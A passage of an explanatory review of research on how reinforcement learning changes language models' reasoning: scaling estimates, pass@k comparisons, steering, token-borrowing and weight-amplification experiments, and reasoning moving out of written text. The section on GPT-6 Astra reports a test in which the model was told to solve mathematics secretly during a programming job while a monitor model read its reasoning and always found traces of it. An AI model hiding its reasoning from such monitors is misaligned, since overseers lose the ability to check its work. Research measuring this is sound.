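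The old model did badly with small token limits largely because it reached the limit before finishing its answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it failed to finish 95% of its AIME answers. When the researchers stopped it at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose by 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 8.9 points on the AIME. In three runs with a training limit of 4,000 tokens, training raised AIME accuracy at that limit by an average of 34.8 points. Learning to finish within the limit can therefore explain only part of the improvement in mathematics.

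Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried to get the 4,000-token model to reason for longer. They deleted its answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. This did not change its AIME score at a limit of 64,000 tokens. They conclude that the training had both compressed the model's reasoning and taught it to stop early. The losses at high limits were smaller when they trained on easier problems, where fewer answers hit the limit during training.

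Sonnet 3.7's straight line may also be unusual. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained versions of several models to write at different lengths and found that accuracy didn't rise steadily with length. Longer reasoning made a model's most common answer more likely to be right, but it also made the answers vary more between attempts, which could outweigh the benefit when the model had only one attempt.

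Newer commercial models also show uneven returns from longer reasoning. In the multiple-choice tests in *ReasonLab* (2026), turning reasoning on produced a large improvement, but raising the token budget after that added little. At the medium setting, the models used only 7–20% of their token budget. The improvement from turning reasoning on was six times as large for GPT-5.4 as for Claude Sonnet 4. *GIM* (2026), which uses a broader set of tasks, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did almost no better at its highest thinking setting than at the one below it. Across models, going from medium to high thinking helped logical reasoning about twice as much as it helped world knowledge.

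These tests vary the amount of reasoning in models that have already had reasoning training, so they don't measure what the training added. Repeating Ord's comparison for a recent model would also require its base model. Ord points out that this would be easy for people inside the leading companies, who have both models. Outsiders who compare successive public releases will also count every other improvement as a benefit of reasoning training.

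### A hundred times the text or ten thousand times the training

Later in October 2025, Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that letting a model use 100 times more compute for each answer, mainly by writing more tokens, improves its score as much as using 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning.

The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, o1's AIME score rises from about 20% to 80% as the compute for each answer increases 100-fold. In the other, it rises from about 33% to 66% as the compute for reinforcement learning increases 100-fold. The second line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, rather than 100 times. Small differences in slope change this figure considerably. If the score rose exactly 33 points per 100-fold increase, the figure would be about 4,300 times.

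OpenAI's later models roughly fit the pattern. Over the training of o1 and then o3, scores on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord only infers that GPT-5 had 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

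Developers could increase reinforcement learning this quickly because they started with little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord therefore expected most further progress from reasoning training to require longer and longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

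Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's evidence is too limited to support such a precise ratio. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and each chart has only a few points. The paper version of Ord's essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, partly addresses this with a labelled chart confirming that both axes cover a 100-fold range. But Epoch AI points to experiments in which one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as fast as another for the same increase in compute. Those experiments were much smaller than o1's training, but if better methods can double the slope, the 10,000-fold figure describes OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025 more than reinforcement learning in general.

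Epoch AI's second objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, by its estimate roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which developers have a strong model write out good reasoning and then train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost.

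Ord's main concern is that the best results available at any time are getting more expensive, which can continue even while older results get cheaper. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he says that tests that ignore cost may not show the problem at all, and that he expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. Distillation also doesn't show that a model needs less written reasoning, because a small model that has learned to imitate long reasoning still writes it out, at a lower price per token.

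Greenblatt (2026) makes a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a new model can do a two-hour job and the old one could do only a one-hour job, we should expect the new model to write about twice as much, just as a person would charge for twice the time. He thinks spending on inference, the compute used to produce answers, should count as scaling up only if it rises relative to the human cost of the same task. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models that could do larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost, though his charts illustrating this use made-up data.

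Ord replied that real cost curves look different from Greenblatt's: o3 was cheaper than the earlier o1 at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Greenblatt answered that these curves, from the research organisation METR, came from stopping models partway through their work, so they don't show how well a model could do by planning for a small budget. Ord accepted this. Greenblatt's distinction doesn't affect the comparison of the two Sonnets, because both attempted the same problems. It matters more when newer models take on longer jobs, because some of the extra text is then part of the work, such as the code in a software project, which even a more capable network has to write.

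Epoch AI nevertheless agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. It sees little sign that more reinforcement learning makes a model do more steps within a single forward pass. It adds that models' ability to reason in a single pass seems to be growing exponentially anyway, and that this growth may depend partly on larger models.

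## What reasoning training changes inside the model

Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights, but we can't tell from a higher score what the new weights do. They may let the network compute something it couldn't compute before, or only change which existing methods it uses and when.

Researchers can investigate what reasoning training changes by testing what the base model can already do when given enough attempts. They can also put something from the trained model, such as a few of its tokens or part of its activations, into the base model and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces.

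### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%. This is pass@*k*, the measure that Gekhman and colleagues used for factual recall, with *k* = 256. Researchers usually generate *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

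pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers chosen at random are all wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@*k* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of its training:

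| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score with one attempt. With 256 attempts, however, the base model scored higher than the trained one, and the gap widened with further training.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual problems as well as mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model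 more likely to write solutions it could already write, and less likely to write unusual ones. By contrast, a distilled model, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, beat its base model however many attempts both had.

The base models could have reached some correct answers by guessing, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a thousand attempts leave plenty of room for luck. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one sound solution. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests. The evidence that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model is weaker. The base model assigned high probabilities to those solutions, but the researchers made this comparison on only two problems.

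More fundamentally, pass@*k* can't distinguish a missing ability from an unreliable one. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will succeed in 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.013% of attempts, and pass@256 will be about 3%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 97%, the model will solve the problem on about 30% of first attempts, even though it is using the same method as before.

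### Why training can miss the hardest problems

The result may say more about how these researchers trained their models than about reinforcement learning in general. Most of the training in these studies uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of solutions to each problem and a program marks each one 1 or 0. The advantage of solution *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

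where *r* is the mark. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If one solution in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong solution's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary training therefore can't use problems the base model never solves. They looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. But some of the new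 ability presumably came from the teacher, so the gain partly reflects a small amount of distillation.

Other researchers reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that such rewards raised the frequency of one behaviour in a small Qwen3 model from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, while rewarding only the complete result failed. It presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than select from what the base model can already do. However, a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of attempts has about a 72% chance of occurring at least once in 256 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' standard the base model could already do it.

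*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is better evidence because it includes types of programming problem that the base model failed in every one of many attempts. Training with only right-or-wrong rewards failed there too, for the reason above. The model learned to solve such problems when training began with rewards for partial success and later switched to right-or-wrong rewards.

### Learning which method to use

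In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic problems in which made-up symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The first kind is easiest to solve by working forwards through the operations, and the second by working backwards.

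The researchers trained one version of the model on written solutions that always worked forwards, another on solutions that always worked backwards, and a third on both, with the method chosen at random for each problem. All three scored about 80% on short problems. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding only correct answers. The forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%, while the model trained on both methods reached at least 95%.

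Most of that model's improvement came from choosing the right method for each problem. It also made fewer mistakes in applying each method, but this helped less. The researchers saw no new methods emerge. They suggest that the same process may explain why reasoning models so often go back and correct themselves. In their view, the base model can already do this, and training makes it more common because it improves results. That is plausible, but the experiment used one small model and an artificial task with two methods, while a base model trained on much of the internet has learned far more.

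### Steering a base model into reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a similar idea on models trained for ordinary mathematics. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model indicates what kind of reasoning should come next. The method has four steps:

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. These correspond to behaviours such as checking a result, going back or setting a subgoal.
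2. They ran the base model over the same text and marked the places where the two models predicted different next tokens.
3. For each category, they found a vector, or list of numbers, to add to the base model's activations a little over a third of the way up its layers. They adjusted the vector until it made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token.
4. On a new problem, both models predict every token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, the software adds that category's vector, and the base model chooses the token.

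The result is a recovery rate:

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning score − base score)

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, so it recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or 60%.

For four models trained only with reinforcement learning, recovery averaged about 76% across three sets of mathematics problems. The software had to steer only about 5–12% of the tokens. Recovery averaged about 11% for five models that had learned by imitating written reasoning, one of which had reinforcement learning afterwards. The difference remains when the base model is the same, as it is for these three:

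| Reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Recovery on GSM8K | Recovery on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. This fits Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. The choice of which behaviour to steer towards also mattered. In two of the models, steering towards a random category recovered only 20–28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method, and random vectors made the base model worse.

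The hybrid is still far from a base model reasoning alone, because the reasoning model reads every token and chooses when to intervene. A network may have to notice that something is wrong with a line before it can recognise that the line needs checking, and training could have improved that internal computation. In this experiment, any such improvement counts as learning "when". Solutions were also limited to 2,048 tokens, so the results may not apply to much longer reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they may have failed to find the right vectors for the distilled models, which alone could explain the low recovery.

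### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) replace some of a base model's tokens with those of a trained model. Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with reinforcement learning both predict each token. If their top choices differ, the trained model's choice goes into the text. Otherwise, the base model continues as usual. They test this on 120 AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

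| | Problems correct | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text but affected much more of it, because the base model continued from each one. Its average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's 6,504. At that length, 4% is about 250 tokens, which is still a large number of decisions per solution.

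More than a third of the gain came from a single word, "Alright". The trained model nearly always begins "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often starts calculating at once. That opening may simply lead the base model to continue with the kind of text in which someone works through a problem at length.

The later choices are harder to imitate. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5%. The researchers also examined successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16. Three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were words such as "Wait" and "Alright". The timing and context of each choice seem to matter more than the words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning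 may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong.

Another 2% of the borrowed tokens were numbers. This is one way borrowing tokens differs from Venhoff and colleagues' steering, since a borrowed number can be the result of a calculation the base model would have got wrong. The 90.5% may therefore include some better computation as well as better timing.

The study also complicates Yue and colleagues' conclusion. If training only made the base model's likely solutions more likely, a sampling method that does the same thing without training should recover the gain. Zhang and colleagues tried such a method, and on AIME problems it did no better overall than always taking the base model's most likely token. They did reproduce the original finding. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. But the base model with tokens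 borrowed from the trained model solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model, though not quite a significant one over the base model alone. The trained model's choices apparently help even on problems where its own solutions have become too similar to one another.

### Training with thinking mode off

Developers often train a model with thinking mode off and report that it got better at reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tests where that improvement comes from, using three Qwen3 models that can run with thinking on or off. Both modes use the same weights, and the software turns thinking off by putting an empty thinking block at the end of the prompt. The study trained the models on mathematics problems with thinking off, then tested them on 90 AIME problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

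| Qwen3-8B | Problems correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, before training | 17% | 2,700 tokens |
| Thinking off, after training | 43% | 7,200 tokens |
| Thinking on, before training | 74% | 16,000–18,000 tokens |

After training, words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 13 times per answer, up from 1.3. The original model compared pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one of its own written with thinking off. In 94% of pairs, it rated the trained model's answer as more typical of its thinking mode.

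The model's activations changed in the same direction. The researchers had the original model read the same text with thinking on and off, and called the average difference in a middle layer *v*. They then measured how much training had changed the activations with thinking off, called this change *δ*, and calculated how far it goes along *v*:

*α* = (*δ* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

An *α* of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means the full distance. *α* reached 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. A change of about the same size went in other directions, so training also did something else.

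#### Amplifying the change in the weights

These measurements show that the trained model resembles its old thinking mode, which could be a side effect of learning to solve problems better. The researchers therefore amplified what training had done. If training changes the weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, they can set the weights to

*W* + *c* × Δ*W*

with *c* greater than 1, without training the model any further. As *c* rose, the model started writing the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block and the marker earned no reward. The original model never did this in 1,260 answers with thinking off. At *c* = 3, the marker appeared in 51% of answers, almost always near the end, where it would appear in thinking mode.

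Accuracy rose to as much as 72%, but never passed the 74% that the original model scores with thinking on. If training had taught the model better ways to solve problems, amplifying the change might have raised accuracy above 74%. This evidence is only suggestive, because weights so far from any that training produced could fail for other reasons, and the researchers tried the different values of *c* on the same 90 problems.

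#### Exchanging eight dimensions of the activations

The most direct test exchanges part of the activations between the two models. At each layer, the researchers found eight directions that capture the difference between thinking on and thinking off, using only the original model. Qwen3-8B's activation lists have 4,096 numbers, so this is a very small part of them. While the trained model wrote an answer, the original model read the same tokens. At almost every layer, the software then changed the trained model's activations *h* to

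*h* + *QQ*ᵀ(*h*₀ − *h*)

where *h*₀ is the original model's activations and *Q* contains the eight directions. This replaces the trained model's values along those directions with the original's and leaves everything else alone.

In this test, the original model scored 18.9% and the trained model 41.1%. After the exchange, the trained model scored 24.4%, losing 75% of the 22.2 points that training had added, and its answers shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. The opposite exchange gave the original model half of the gain, raising its score to 30.0%, and lengthened its answers from 2,700 tokens to 4,500. Exchanging the eight directions in which activations vary most removed only 22% of the gain, and exchanging eight random directions removed none of it.

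The researchers also traced how the model detects that thinking mode is off. A few attention heads, the units within a layer that look up earlier tokens, read the empty thinking block. When the researchers blocked the 5% of heads that attend to it most from reading it, the original model moved 78% of the way to thinking mode. Blocking the same number of random heads moved it 3%. Much of the change from training passes through the same heads, and copying the output of one of them from the trained model reproduced 44% of the shift.

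Training rewards correct answers without directly rewarding thinking mode, but correct answers tend to resemble thinking mode slightly more than wrong answers to the same question do. One training step with the real rewards moved the model slightly towards thinking mode, while a step with the rewards shuffled among the answers did not. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to be enough to bring thinking mode back.

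#### What a higher score with thinking off can show

Most of Qwen3-8B's 26-point improvement went away when the researchers reversed the shift towards thinking mode. That shift happens inside the network, but much of its benefit probably comes through the longer text it produces, which had reached 7,200 tokens per answer by the end of training. The 26 points therefore shouldn't all be counted as internal gain. The quarter that remained after the reversal might come from more accurate steps, better text or more capable forward passes, and these tests don't show which.

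Qwen3 had also been through the reasoning training that produced its thinking mode before the experiment began. The study shows that later training can reuse an ability the model already has, but not how the model acquired it.

### The same carries, better working

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looks at internal computation and written steps in the same model. The developers of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct released three copies of it, saved after it had learned from example answers, after training on which of two answers is better, and after reinforcement learning. Dalton gave all three copies addition problems with two, four or six digits, where the correct carries are always known.

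Probes could read the carries from the activations about equally well before preference training and after reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had greatly improved the model's internal addition, we might expect the carries to become easier to read. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Dalton tried several ways of changing a carry inside the network, and none reliably changed the answer to match.

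Dalton gave each of the three copies of the model working that the other copies had written and asked for the answer. This is close to the exchange of steps that would separate writing better steps from using them better. Given the same working, all three copies did about equally well, and all three did better with working from the copy that had been through reinforcement learning. Training had therefore made the model better at writing useful working, with little sign that it had become better at using it.

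The working may have revealed the answer, though. After reinforcement learning, the model also sometimes failed to stop writing, especially on six-digit problems, and the study concentrates on solutions it finished. On problems it finished both ways, writing steps raised accuracy by 6.2 points over answering at once. Only this copy showed a statistically significant benefit from writing, but the benefit was not significantly larger than before preference training.

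### Combining old skills into new ones

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from tasks that combine simpler skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that models can learn new skills by combining ones they already have. They tested this with transformations of strings of letters. For example, a model might know what *f* and *g* each do to a string but have to learn to work out *f*(*g*(*x*)).

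It's usually hard to rule out that a model saw similar combinations before reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by training a transformer from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so its training data was fully known. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the earlier version had rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations they had not practised. The models learned balanced arrangements such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before deeply nested ones.

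Models don't always manage to combine the skills they learn. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills, deliberately leaving out problems that combined them. The models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed problems that needed both. They also scored near zero on most problems that called for a new approach. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 30 billion parameters then scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Models seem to learn to combine skills mainly when the training problems require it.

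Even a new ability may be a text gain, if the model has to write down *g*(*x*) before it can apply *f*.

### From small open models to frontier models

The studies that look inside models or borrow from them use open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, and test them almost entirely on mathematics. Their training runs are also short. Qwen3-8B's gain with thinking off took 67 steps, and Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above took 450. Companies train their best models for much longer, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

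*KARL* (2026) suggests that it can, at least on some tasks. It trained GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger open model, to answer questions through many steps of searching for information. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle this, because Yue and colleagues' base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds. But searching gives a model new information as it works, and Yue and colleagues suggested that this kind of interaction might help training go beyond the base model.

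We shouldn't assume that the 76% for reinforcement learning alone applies to commercial models, where the share could be higher or lower. A larger base model probably knows more methods, so more of the improvement would come from choosing between them. Venhoff and colleagues' results for distilled models fit this, since steering recovered almost nothing for the smallest and more for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. But developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as they did for QwQ-32B, where steering recovered only about 20% of the gap.

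In Greenblatt's tests without chain of thought (no-CoT), scores rose from one frontier model to the next, but those models differ in more than their reasoning training. Developers could isolate the effect of that training by giving no-CoT tests to copies of the same frontier model saved before, during and after it.

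## How reasoning can move out of the text

Several recent models write less than their predecessors while scoring higher, perhaps because their networks now do some of the steps internally. Developers can also train a model to stop writing out particular steps, or build networks that carry intermediate results forward as activations instead of words.

### Newer models write less

In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score of 27% with 8.6 times fewer tokens (about 5 million instead of 43 million). However, the models ran at different settings, with o4-mini at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at low. The total cost fell only threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. That may mean a larger network did more computation for each token, although prices also depend on what OpenAI chooses to charge.

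OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, so a score of 27% is no longer remarkable. The safety report released with the model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), says that Astra's chains of thought are shorter and less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that more of them are empty or nearly empty. The report describes a "reduced propensity and necessity" for putting reasoning into words.

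Propensity is how much a model tends to write out its reasoning, and necessity is how much it needs that text to reach the answer. No-CoT tests measure necessity by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When OpenAI tested Astra this way, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it had to reply immediately with a number and had no room to reason in the reply.

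The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models competition problems and required them to answer immediately. It estimated that Astra fails half the time on problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, and Sol on problems that take 3.6 minutes. Greenblatt's rougher estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3.5 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

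Astra still needs text for longer work. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then told it to solve them secretly during a programming job. Astra solved some of them, but a second model that read its reasoning and actions always found signs of the mathematics.

### What Astra leaves out

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares the written reasoning of Astra, Sol and two Claude models. Companies hide these models' raw chains of thought, and the researchers caution that the text they studied may not match the hidden reasoning.

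One problem required checking that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161. Sol wrote out 416,100 + 4,161 = 420,261. Claude Opus 4.8 split the product into 404,000 and 16,261 and added them. Astra wrote only the division and "yes". In a chemistry problem, the models had to count the outer electrons in a molecule with 12 carbon, 18 hydrogen and 6 oxygen atoms. Sol and Opus 4.8 first wrote how many electrons each kind of atom contributes, while Astra began with 48 + 18 + 36 = 102.

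Astra spent similar proportions of its text on planning, exploring and checking as the other models did, so it hadn't simply stopped doing one of these. The larger difference was in how the solutions branched. The researchers turned each solution to a mathematics problem into a tree whose nodes are passages of reasoning. Its depth is the last stage of the solution that the model reached, and its width is the largest number of nodes at any one stage. These are the medians:

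| | Width | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

All four models went through about as many stages, but Astra made far fewer detours on the way.

Luo and colleagues also report the models' scores with normal reasoning switched off and on. They used 80 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects.

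| | Reasoning | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | off | 42.5% | 72.5% | 25.0% | not available |
| | on | 77.5% | 86.3% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | off | 52% | 58% | 47% | not available |
| | on | 77% | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | off | 17% | 24% | 13% | not available |
| | on | 21% | 33% | 25% | 35% |

Turning reasoning on added 72.5 points to Sol's mathematics score and only 13.8 to Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 may have gained less because it wrote more working in its reply when reasoning was off, so the smaller gain isn't clear evidence that it does more of its mathematics internally. Such working helped Sol, whose score on problems from one of the competitions rose from 39.4% to 60.6% when the researchers left reasoning off and asked it to work step by step in the reply.

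Astra has no scores with reasoning off because OpenAI doesn't let customers turn it off completely. The table therefore can't show how much of Astra's 97.5% depends on text. With reasoning on, Astra and Sol did equally well on the mathematics problems, so Astra's shorter solutions didn't lower its score there.

### Less waste or more internal work

When a model writes less, reasoning has moved into the network only if the network now computes something the model used to write out. Suppose a model used to multiply 37 × 48 in three lines and then check the result with a second calculation. If it drops the line 37 × 8 = 296, the network has to work out that product while producing other text. Dropping a check that never changes the answer also shortens the text, but the network computes nothing extra.

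Models write a lot of reasoning they don't need. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, sampled answers from many points in models' reasoning and found that a model often settles on the right answer early and then keeps writing. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to detect when a model had already reached its final answer. Ending the reasoning at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

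If 68% of o4-mini's text on FrontierMath had been unnecessary, cutting it would have reduced 43 million tokens to about 14 million, still well above GPT-5.2's 5 million. The remaining gap doesn't measure internal work, because the comparison mixes different models and tasks, and a better model also makes fewer wrong starts.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that Astra's shorter text is mostly a sign of ability, because a capable model gets more right the first time and backtracks less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody takes this as a sign that Sol is hiding its reasoning.

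The narrow trees support Raschka's explanation, while the unwritten arithmetic and the jump in no-CoT ability suggest that the network now does more of the work internally. The two explanations overlap, because a network may have to compare several approaches before it writes anything in order to choose the right one at the first attempt, whereas an earlier model might have tried them in writing. A shorter solution with fewer dead ends can therefore contain less waste and still depend on more internal computation.

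Another experiment by Luo and colleagues fits the idea that Astra's text omits some of its work. They gave each model's reasoning, without its final answer, to other models that had to respond with their own reasoning turned off. Reasoning from Sol and Opus 4.8 worked almost equally well for every recipient. With Astra's reasoning, strong recipients nearly matched Astra's accuracy, but weaker ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, fell short. Some of the weaker models gave a wrong answer even when the right one appeared in the text. They may be unable to fill in the steps that Astra skipped, though they could also have trouble with its clipped style. The researchers suggest testing this by writing the missing steps back in and seeing whether the weaker models improve.

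### Training the steps away

Developers can remove written steps deliberately. In a method Deng and colleagues described in 2024, a model first learns from full solutions, and the developers then delete the written steps a few at a time as training continues. For 37 × 48, the model might first write all three lines, then only two, and finally give 1776 straight after the question. Bai and colleagues' small network learned to multiply without written steps through the same gradual removal.

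Written steps can also disappear during training without anyone deleting them. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models on grade-school mathematics, programming questions and commonsense questions. They trained the models for 100 rounds, with 32 attempts per round, and rewarded only the final answer. At first the models wrote more without becoming more accurate, and then their accuracy rose as their text kept getting longer. Later, accuracy levelled off and the text became shorter. By the end, the models kept their performance when the researchers switched reasoning off.

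Singh and colleagues compare this to a person who first performs a skill consciously and later does it automatically. However, the models got worse at the two kinds of task they weren't training on, and the decline began at about the time their text started to shrink. They may have been learning shortcuts for one type of question instead of moving a general method inside the network. Two of the three tasks were multiple choice, which makes shortcuts easier to find. The share of fully correct written reasoning fell as accuracy rose, but the researchers counted any skipped step as an error, so shorter reasoning was bound to score worse.

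Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, tests this more directly with questions about documents that can run to hundreds of pages. For each training question, a model rated every page's relevance from 0 to 10 and extracted the evidence on it. Veselka kept up to 24 of the most relevant pages, sorted them, and used this list as the written reasoning. In 95% of the training examples, the prompt included a special control token and the response included the reasoning, while the other 5% had neither.

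He then applied only part of the change that training had made to the weights, multiplying it by a number below 1, *α*. The thinking-leakage researchers instead amplified the change in Qwen3-8B's weights by multiplying it by more than 1. At *α* = 0.5, a version of Mistral Small 3.1 wrote out reasoning for 77% of the questions and averaged 1,637 tokens per response. At *α* = 0.25, it wrote no separate reasoning and averaged 132 tokens, but kept the benefit of the training.

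With the lower setting, Qwen3 VL 32B scored 58.3% on MMLongBench-Doc, a standard test of this skill, up from 55.4% before. A model seven times its size scored 57.0%, and human experts score 65.8%.

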